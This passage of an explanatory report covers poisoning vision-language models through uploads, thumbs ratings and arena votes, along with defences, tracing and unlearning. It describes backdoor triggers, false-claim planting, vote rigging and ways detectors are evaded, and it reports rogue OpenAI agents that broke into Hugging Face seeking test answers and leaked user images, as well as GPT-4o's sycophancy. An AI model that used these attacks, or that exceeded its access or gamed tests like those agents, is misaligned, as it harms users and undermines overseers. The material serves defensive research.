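- σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
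- *β* is a positive number that controls how strongly the loss responds to *m*.

At the start the two models are identical, so *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred reply about 148 times as likely as before and the rejected reply about 148 times less likely, *m* rises to 10 and, with *β* at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31. Training therefore tends to make the preferred reply more likely, but the loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so it can fall even if both replies become less likely.

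A thumbs rating has no second reply to compare with. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) handles this case. It raises the probability of a reply with a thumbs-up and lowers that of a reply with a thumbs-down:

loss = 1 − σ(*fβ*(*r* − *z*₀))

The rating *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term *r* is the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's new probability to its original one, and *z*₀ measures how far the model has moved overall.

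Neither loss depends on whether the approved reply is true or who approved it. If both models in an arena misread the electricity bill and the woman votes for the politer answer, training raises the probability of a wrong amount. Training on a thumbs-down for "£61.50" makes that reply less likely but doesn't teach the model to answer "£84.20".

### Planting false claims with prompts and ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who can only write prompts and rate replies. This is closer to an uploader's position than the attacks described earlier, because the attacker never writes a reply. However, the study used no images, only text models with 7 billion parameters.

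The attacker's prompts supplied a false claim, which the model repeated in some replies but not in others. The attacker voted for the false replies and against the true ones. Hillel and colleagues simulated these logs, mixed them with ordinary ratings from a public dataset, and trained the models mainly with KTO. They then asked the models questions without the attacker's prompts.

| Planted behaviour | Training method | Poisoned and clean ratings | Test | Before | After |
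|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about an invented animal | KTO | 200 and 1,800 | Choice of two answers | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompt |
| False financial news | KTO | 100 and 10,000 | Choice of two answers | 34% | 73% |
| Code with a security flaw | KTO | 200 and 1,800 | Open-ended | Not given | 60% |
| False factual claims | KTO | 5,000 and 5,000 | Open-ended | Not given | 16% |
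| False claim about an invented animal | DPO | 200 and 1,800 | Choice of two answers | 5% | 11% |
| False claim about an invented animal | DPO | 200 and 1,800 | Open-ended | Not given | 5% |

For the invented animal, the model chose the false claim 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. It had lost its strong preference for the true claim but did not clearly favour the false one. The 65% and 73% results are better evidence of a shift towards favouring the false claim.

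The factual attacks mostly failed on open questions, which are closer to ordinary use. Even with 2,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 5,000, the models returned to their original answers. Reaching 16% took 5,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 10,000. Insecure code was much easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than overturning a fact. A company that wanted favourable descriptions of its products might therefore succeed more easily than the friends in the moonfruit example.

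The attack was much weaker under DPO (11%) than under KTO (51% or 65%), although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. They don't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model.

The attack was weaker because the attacker didn't control the training examples. When the researchers put the false answers about the animal directly into the training data, the model chose them 97% of the time, and 93% of its open-ended answers were false. General exam scores hardly changed in either case, so they wouldn't reveal the attack.

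The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for other kinds of poisoning. Adding clean ratings gave little protection. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, and clean ratings on unrelated subjects don't counteract them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback may be harder to poison. It usually trains a separate reward model on the ratings, then uses that model to score new replies. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one attack on this method needed at least 5% of the data, while another succeeded with as little as 1%. Even 1% of a million ratings would be 10,000. These attackers could alter the preference data itself, so the figures don't show what someone who can only rate replies thumbs up or down could do.

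### The missing test with images

Nobody appears to have repeated *LLM Hypnosis* with a vision-language model. The closest evidence comes from Jian and Yang, whose attacker contributes complete preference pairs. Besides the altered images described earlier, they tested ordinary images with the preferences swapped, so that training favoured the wrong reply. This table gives the success rates for the small version of Qwen3-VL.

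| Mistake the attacker wanted | Poisoned share | Swapped preferences, ordinary images | Correct preferences, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling Donald Trump Joe Biden | 2% | 83.8% | 79.8% |
| Calling red cars blue | 5% | 64.0% | 66.5% |
| Calling red traffic lights green | 2% | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Without poison, the model made these mistakes at most 1% of the time. Voting for wrong answers about ordinary photographs worked about as well as the much harder image attack. It also worked under DPO and in open-ended answers, where Hillel and colleagues had little success, so their weak DPO result is not a good reason to trust DPO with unvetted votes.

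Few models call a red light green, so arena voters would have to steer one into the mistake, and the steering would remain in the prompt. Jian and Yang's pairs used plain questions without such steering. Combining their photographs with Hillel and colleagues' method would show how much of the effect remains when the false answer depends on the attacker's prompt.

### What honest ratings reward

Most raters aren't attackers, and their votes are fairly reliable. Chou and colleagues had three PhD students judge 100 battles from VisionArena. Excluding ties, the site's visitors agreed with these experts 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. The experts gave their own preferences, though, so these figures don't measure how often the winning reply was correct.

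Visitors also tended to prefer longer replies. After accounting for each model's overall strength, Chou and colleagues found that the effect of length was more than twice as large for captions (0.46) as for homework (0.19), probably because a homework answer is easier to judge as right or wrong. A model trained on the caption votes could learn to write longer captions without recognizing any more of what is in the picture. A developer could reduce this effect by training mainly on pairs of replies that are similar in length.

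OpenAI had a more serious problem with ratings in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models with reinforcement learning, using reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company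 admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

The ratings were probably only part of the cause, since the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test with the ratings removed, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. But the trial used measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, and a model that has learned to win approval will look better on a test that counts approval. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later said that was the wrong decision.

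A per-account cap would not have prevented this, because no small group was responsible. Millions of people can each press thumbs-up once on a reply that agrees with them. The same could happen with images when people ask for an opinion on their own paintings or hope to hear that a rash is harmless. For such questions, a developer should rely on expert judgements or checked facts and give the uploader's rating little weight.

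### Rigged votes in arenas

Model developers have an obvious reason to cheat in an arena, because a high rank brings customers and publicity. Arenas usually turn votes into ranks with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*s*_B − *s*_A))

where *s*_A and *s*_B are the two scores. A program finds the scores that best fit all the votes together. A vote between B and C can therefore change A's rank, even though A took no part.

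The arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but this gives limited protection against manipulation. Huang, Nasr and colleagues, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), could usually identify a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy from the words in its replies. In their simulation on past Chatbot Arena votes, an attacker needed 3,127 dishonest votes to lift the fifth-ranked model to first. The attacker had to start about 206,000 comparisons to cast those votes because the model rarely appeared.

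*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker can raise a model's ranking more efficiently by voting strategically in every comparison, not only in those that include the model. In a simulation where the attacker knew the models' names, 20,000 votes raised a model by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker manipulated only the comparisons that included it. A few hundred votes were enough for smaller gains.

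Attackers can also raise a model's rank with honest votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) raised models by up to 15 places by adding comparisons in languages where those models did well. For example, Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd to 18th. Every vote matched a real preference, so a check for dishonest voters would find nothing. Giving each language or topic equal weight would help, but attackers could still look for a narrower topic where their model does well.

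These studies used text arenas, but *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that rankings in other arenas, including one for vision, were similarly fragile. None of this shows that anyone has rigged a real arena. Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempts to do so when Huang and colleagues published their study in January 2025.

None of the rigging studies trained a model on the manipulated votes. Training on votes that always favour one company's model would probably teach the new model to imitate that model's style and mistakes, without planting any particular false claim. A rigged ranking could also affect developers who ignore the votes but train on logged replies from the highest-ranked models.

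Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker needs to rig an arena grows roughly in proportion to the arena's size. In *LLM Hypnosis*, by contrast, adding clean ratings gave little protection. A developer therefore can't assume that votes are safe to train on just because the arena's ranking looks stable.

### Weighting raters

A developer could give suspicious raters less weight or none. Min and colleagues tested a rule that ignored a user's next 200 votes after the user made the same choice many times in a row. It removed 80% of the gain from one attack, in which the attacker abstained whenever the target model was absent from the comparison. An attacker can avoid the rule by voting at random in those comparisons.

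They also tested a method from Huang and colleagues that compares each person's votes with those of ordinary users. It detected some attacks, but when the attacker cast about 20% of their votes normally, it caught only about a fifth of them, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. Huang and colleagues found that publishing slightly inaccurate scores made imitation harder, because attackers who copied the public ranking became easier to detect. But this also makes the ranking less useful to everyone else.

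Most arena visitors leave too little history for these methods. VisionArena's 14,031 users averaged about two battles each, and two votes are too few to tell whether someone is careful, dishonest or just unusual. Huang and colleagues also set their test to flag about 1% of honest users, which would be about 140 people in VisionArena. That error rate is acceptable for leaving votes out of training, but too high for banning users.

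Another option is to filter the votes themselves. Min and colleagues discarded votes that contradicted the models' past results, such as a win for a model that the scores gave less than a 30% chance. Even with this filter, their two strongest attacks raised a model's ranking by six or seven places. The filter could also harm training, because a weak model's surprising win on a difficult diagram may be one of the most useful examples in the set.

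### Capping ratings and holding them back

A cap on ratings works like a cap on images. To supply the 200 poisoned ratings in *LLM Hypnosis*, one person would need 20 accounts under a cap of ten, or 200 under a cap of one. Huang and colleagues estimate an attacker's cost as:

cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of identifying the models

Someone planting a false claim in a chat product doesn't need to identify models, so the last term disappears. At an assumed $1 per account, the 20 accounts would cost $20. Training on only a random sample of the ratings would raise the price, as it does for images. Verified logins would raise it further, but they would also lead some honest people to stop voting.

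A developer could also wait a month or two before using ratings. By then it may have closed some of the attacker's accounts, and groups of accounts that approve the same unusual claim would be easier to find. The published studies don't measure how much a delay helps. A delay wouldn't reduce sycophancy, because honest people's ratings would still favor flattering replies.

Before using a thumbs-up, the developer could ask the original model the question again without the user's earlier messages or any answer suggested in the prompt. If the model never gives the approved answer, the developer should drop the rating. This should block claims that come only from the attacker's prompt, including "moonfruit". The check would take about as much compute as regenerating the reply, and it wouldn't detect an altered image that causes the false answer without help from the prompt.

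The most cautious use of a rating is to find mistakes without training on the rating itself. A thumbs-down on the answer "£61.50" would send the bill to a stronger model or a person, who would write "£84.20". If an attacker gave a thumbs-down to a correct answer, the model or person would confirm the answer, and the developer would have spent about two cents on the model or $2.50 on the person. Attackers could still use false ratings to push altered pictures into the training set, so the developer would need to cap and filter these uploads like any others.

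## Testing the model, tracing an upload and removing it

Some poisoned examples may get past the caps, filters and reviewers, but a developer can still catch their effects by testing the trained model before release. If a problem appears later, the developer has to find the uploads that caused it, remove them, and decide what to do about models already trained on them.

### Training with and without the uploads

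The most direct test is to train two models from the same starting point, one with the uploads and one without. The second model should get an equal number of trusted examples on similar topics in place of the uploads, because training on less data would also change its behavior. The developer then asks both models the same questions and looks for answers that differ.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two models trained on identical data differ slightly. The developer needs several runs of each kind to learn how much the answers vary by chance. Repeated runs are affordable for a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples. For the largest models, the developer might have to compare smaller models instead and hope the result carries over.

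An average score would hide most attacks. Suppose the uploads make a model call tomatoes "moonfruit" in 90% of the photographs that show them, but only one test question in 2,000 shows a tomato. The average score falls by less than 0.05 percentage points. In a separate test of 200 tomato photographs, the model would make the error about 180 times. Developers should therefore score each topic separately and write extra tests for subjects that attract attackers, such as politicians, brands and medicines.

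Developers can also retrain the model with one source left out at a time. If an error disappears only when the arena data is missing, that data is the likely source. Repeatedly splitting the data in half at random is less reliable, even though 17 rounds would in theory narrow 100,000 examples to one. If an attack needs 40 examples and the set contains 60, a random split puts about 30 in each half, and a model trained on either half won't misbehave. Splitting by account, date or topic is more likely to keep an attacker's examples together.

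### Why tests miss an unknown trigger

A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests. In *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in LLaDA-V, a vision-language model that fills in a reply over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The trigger, a small black square in the corner of the image, made the model start its reply with a fixed marker. The backdoored model scored 49.56 on the MMMU benchmark, slightly above the clean model's 49.11. It produced the marker for 92.5% of images with the square and for none of the 200 test images without it, so even a tester who knew about the marker would not have found it in those 200 images.

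The tester could add black squares to the test images, but would first have to guess that the trigger was a square. There are about 10^2,890 ways to colour a patch of 20 × 20 pixels. The tester wouldn't need to try them all, because a model may react to patches that resemble the trigger. But attackers can also blend a faint second picture over the whole image, bend the image slightly, or require two triggers at once.

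Testing ordinary photographs until the trigger turns up by chance is no better. If one photograph in a million contains it, the tester needs about three million for a 95% chance of including one that does.

The uploads are a better source of test images, because a poisoned upload usually contains the trigger. A developer could show every uploaded image to two models, one trained with the uploads and one without, and look for groups of images to which the model trained with them gives the same strange answer. None of the studies described here tried this on user uploads. The test could also mislead a developer if the attacker used Shadowcast. The model trained without the uploads might call the altered photograph of Joe Biden "Donald Trump", while the poisoned model correctly names Biden, and a reviewer would probably count that as an improvement.

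### Training that weakens backdoors

Some researchers change the training method to weaken backdoors. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) proposes one such method, which doesn't require the developer to know the trigger or which examples are poisoned.

The method makes a second copy of each training image and disturbs a random patch covering 1% to 5% of it, for example by masking it or filling it with noise. The model processes both copies. If it has learned a backdoor, it tends to give almost exactly the same planted reply to both, whereas its ordinary descriptions vary a little. The method therefore adds three penalties to the usual loss:

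total loss = usual loss + λ₁ × *D* + λ₂ × *S* + λ₃ × *C*

*D* is the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two copies, so reducing it discourages the model from relying on one small patch. *S* is the similarity between the probabilities the model gives to the reply's tokens for each copy, so reducing it discourages a fixed reply. *C* grows when the model puts too much probability on a single next token, which keeps *S* from distorting the model's normal answers. Each λ sets the strength of one penalty.

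Fang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data so that images containing a trigger would make the model output "banana". The table gives their results for the OpenFlamingo model. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely the model's descriptions of ordinary images match human ones, and higher is better.

| Trigger | Attack success, usual training | Attack success, with the defence | Caption score, usual training | Caption score, with the defence |
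|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean training data) | 0.3% | 0.8% | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| Small patch | 98.9% | 48.7% | 1.5 | 45.5 |
| Second picture blended in | 98.5% | 58.6% | 1.9 | 41.3 |
| Faint, smooth pattern | 98.9% | 38.7% | 78.9 | 83.1 |
| Slight bending of the image | 96.7% | 45.8% | 74.2 | 78.0 |
| Pattern made for each image | 98.1% | 27.1% | 80.4 | 84.6 |
| Two triggers at once | 98.9% | 30.7% | 79.6 | 83.7 |

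The defence helped against every trigger, but attacks still succeeded 27% to 59% of the time. At 27%, an attacker who tried five different photographs would have about a 79% chance of at least one success, if each attempt were independent. The defence also lowered the caption score on clean data from 98.9 to 89.4.

The first two attacks are less worrying than they seem from their success rates, because they almost destroyed the model's ability to describe ordinary images. Any developer would have noticed this and discarded the model.

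It is doubtful whether the method suits the documents and homework problems that people upload. If the amount due on an electricity bill is £84.20, that is the right answer for both copies, whichever corner of the picture a program covers, but the second penalty discourages the model from giving the same answer for both. Fang and colleagues argue that the penalty has little effect on normal examples, but they tested it only on older models and on image captions, which people can word in many ways. A developer should check its effect on reading text and numbers before using it on uploads.

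### The records that tracing needs

Suppose a released model starts calling tomatoes "moonfruit", and a reviewer finds one of the photographs that caused it. The developer needs to know who else sent such pictures, which filters they passed and which models were trained on them. It can find out only if it recorded this information at the time.

| Record | What the developer can find with it |
|---|---|
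| Exact checksum and similarity hash of the image | The same file, and resized or recompressed copies |
| Code for the account | Other uploads from the same person |
| Date and channel | Uploads that arrived together; the terms that applied |
| Consent state and reason for eligibility | Whether the developer may still use the upload |
| Filter and review results, with program versions | Other uploads that passed for the same reason |
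| Source of the reply | Other examples with replies from the same model or person |
| Training runs and saved models | Every model that learned from the example |

Each processed copy also needs a link to the original. The training copy of the woman's bill is smaller than her photograph and has black boxes over her details, so its checksum is different. If she requests deletion of the photograph and the company searches only for the original's checksum, the training copy will remain.

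Removing a user's name and address from a picture hardly affects tracing, but removing the link to her account affects it much more. Suppose an attacker uploaded 10,000 different photographs, 200 from each of 50 accounts, and about ten of them entered the training set. If the developer finds one and has kept the account code, it can look up the other 199 uploads from that account, then search for accounts with similar habits. Without the code, it can search only for similar images. If the photographs show different scenes, it may delete the one it found and miss the rest.

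A compromise is to replace the account number with a code that a program computes from the number and a secret key. The same account always gets the same code, so the training team can count and group uploads without knowing who sent them. A separate team holds the key and uses it only for an investigation or a deletion request. Without a key, anyone who knew the method could compute the codes for a billion possible account numbers and find the match.

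This arrangement still gives users less privacy than complete removal would. The training team can see everything that one unnamed person uploaded, and a payslip, a school letter and a view from a window may together identify that person. The developer could destroy the key after a set period, such as a year. It could then no longer trace older uploads to an account, but it could still group them by code.

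### Fifty-three images posted online

Stored uploads are a risk even if nobody has poisoned them. One example is the 53 ChatGPT images, mentioned earlier, that OpenAI's agents posted on image-hosting sites. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September 2026 during a review of its agents' activity. It began the review after some of them broke into Hugging Face in July while looking for the answers to a test.

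*OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the agents apparently got the images by opening the company's training data. The links were unlisted, so the sites didn't show them publicly, but anyone with the address could open them, and Begeek remarked that such links are not secure.

*OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the leaks happened before OpenAI added new safeguards in response to the Hugging Face break-in. At the time of the disclosure, OpenAI was still trying to get the last images taken down, and Mills concluded that some remained public.

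OpenAI didn't tell Reuters when the agents had posted the images or whether the images showed real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. It also didn't say exactly which sites the agents had used. The number of images is slightly uncertain too. Constantin and Oreskovic both report 53 images, but The Brussels Times thought the 53 cases might be 53 users, each with several pictures.

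The images had gone through OpenAI's usual privacy steps, which include a program called Privacy Filter. Three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that some personal details may remain. The same steps prevented OpenAI from warning the people who had uploaded the images. If it had kept a code for each account and a separate key linking the codes to users, it could have warned them, but an agent or a thief could also have found the key.

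This was not a poisoning case, as nobody is known to have planted anything in the training data and nothing in the disclosure suggests that a model learned something false. A developer can reduce the risk of a similar incident by promptly deleting rejected uploads and keeping training images where agents with internet access can't open them. Keeping the selected images for less time also helps, because there are fewer to protect. A company that selects 1,000 images a day has 30,000 to protect if it keeps each for 30 days, and about 1.8 million if it keeps each for five years.

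### What deletion and a later opt-out change

The big chat companies keep uploads for very different lengths of time. The periods below come from their 2025 policies and may have changed.

| Company | User allows training | User refuses training | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Five years | 30 days | Five years for rated conversations; up to two years for conversations flagged as misuse |
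| Google | 18 months, unless the user chooses another period | Up to 72 hours | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Same | Copies no longer linked to an account, or needed for security or legal reasons |

Deleting a chat may not remove its images from a training set, because Google and OpenAI both make exceptions to deletion. Google keeps reviewed chats even if the user deletes the original conversation. OpenAI's exception for unlinked copies could cover the copies it has prepared for training.

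Opting out later usually affects only future training. Anthropic promised in its 2025 terms to leave a user's stored conversations out of future training runs after the user turned the setting off, but the data would remain in runs already started and models already trained. OpenAI's promise covers new conversations, as described earlier.

Suppose the woman's bill enters a training run in May and she opts out in June. Under Anthropic's rule, the May run can continue, but a new run in September has to leave the bill out. A developer that reused its May dataset without checking her setting again would break that rule. But deleting the bill or leaving it out of later runs doesn't change the May model's parameters, and people may keep using that model for years.

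### The Everalbum order

Regulators can require a company to delete models trained on users' photographs as well as the photographs themselves. The main precedent is a 2021 settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Everalbum, a California company whose app, Ever, stored people's photos and videos. In 2017 the company added a feature that used facial recognition to group photos by the people in them.

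The FTC accused Everalbum of deceiving users about facial recognition and about deletion. The company had told some customers that closing their accounts would permanently delete their photos. According to the FTC's explanation of the case, until at least October 2019 the company indefinitely kept the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts.

The order required Everalbum to delete those photos and all the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed using Ever users' photos or videos. *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*, by Singer and Goodyear, dates the final approval to 6 May 2021. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) described the settlement as apparently the FTC's first to require a company to delete what it had built with improperly obtained data as well as the data itself.

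The order covered models developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric information, so a company can't keep a model by showing that the photos were a small share of its training data. But the word "biometric" limits the clause to information about people's bodies, so a photographed electricity bill would fall outside it. The order was also a settlement with one company over deceptive statements, and it doesn't establish that every developer must delete a model whenever a user withdraws consent.

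Such a problem can last for years. OkCupid, a dating site, gave about three million user photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, in breach of its own privacy policy. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026. Reuters' *AI company deleted OkCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai then deleted the photos and the facial recognition models trained on them, 12 years after the transfer. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing. Companies that receive images from an arena may also have to delete models because of someone else's mistake.

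### Retraining or unlearning

The surest way to remove an upload's influence but keep the model is to go back to a version saved before training used the upload, then repeat the later training without it. How much the developer must repeat depends on when the upload entered training. A developer that added uploads only in the last 2% of training repeats that 2%, while one that mixed them in from the beginning has to start again.

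The developer also has to check any successor whose training set includes replies written by the old model. The successor may have learned the same false claim from those replies without training on the original upload. Retraining the old model wouldn't correct the successor.

Approximate unlearning is cheaper. The developer adjusts the finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never trained on certain examples. One simple version uses this loss:

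loss = −*L*(examples to forget) + λ × *L*(examples to keep)

*L* is the ordinary training loss, and λ controls how strongly the developer protects the rest of the model's behaviour. The minus sign means that training makes the unwanted replies less likely. This may take only a short run, but suppressing replies about one electricity bill could make the model worse at reading others. The model may also still reveal the same information in response to a different question. The only full check is to compare the result with a retrained model, but the developer chose this method to avoid the expense of retraining.

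Dropping the poisoned examples and continuing to train is not enough to remove a backdoor. Wan and colleagues tested an ideal filter that found every poisoned example, then trained their backdoored models on the remaining data. They appear to have continued from the backdoored parameters, since a model trained from scratch on clean data could hardly have learned the trigger.

| Behaviour planted in LLaDA-V | Backdoored model | After more training without the poison | After Wan and colleagues' method |
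|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | 98.5% | 95.0% | 1.0% |
| Adding a fixed marker | 92.5% | 74.5% | 0.5% |
| Describing a dog as a boat | 94.5% | 78.5% | 0.5% |

Their own method finds the parts of each training image that most affect the reply and hides 30% of them from the model. This usually hides the trigger, so the backdoored model writes a normal answer. The researchers then train the model on the complete image with that answer, so it learns to ignore the trigger. MMMU scores changed by no more than one point.

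The results are impressive, but the method relies on the way LLaDA-V fills gaps in its input, and most vision-language models work differently. Every test used training data that was at least 10% poisoned, far more than an uploader could probably achieve. The model also wrote the replacement answers, so they would contain its ordinary mistakes.

The method also trains on the poisoned images again, which is fine for defeating an attacker but not when a user has asked for a photograph to be deleted. A developer with a poisoned model can withdraw it, go back to the previous version, and judge any repair by whether the bad behaviour disappears. To honour a deletion request in full, the developer has to remove the image's influence even if the image never caused a visible problem.

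A developer can measure how well its unlearning works. Before training, it could add a few hundred invented documents to the dataset, such as bills from fictional electricity companies. After training, it would apply unlearning to half of them and ask the model about all of them. If the model still answered questions about the unlearned documents better than a model that had never trained on them, the developer would know not to tell users that unlearning had removed their data.
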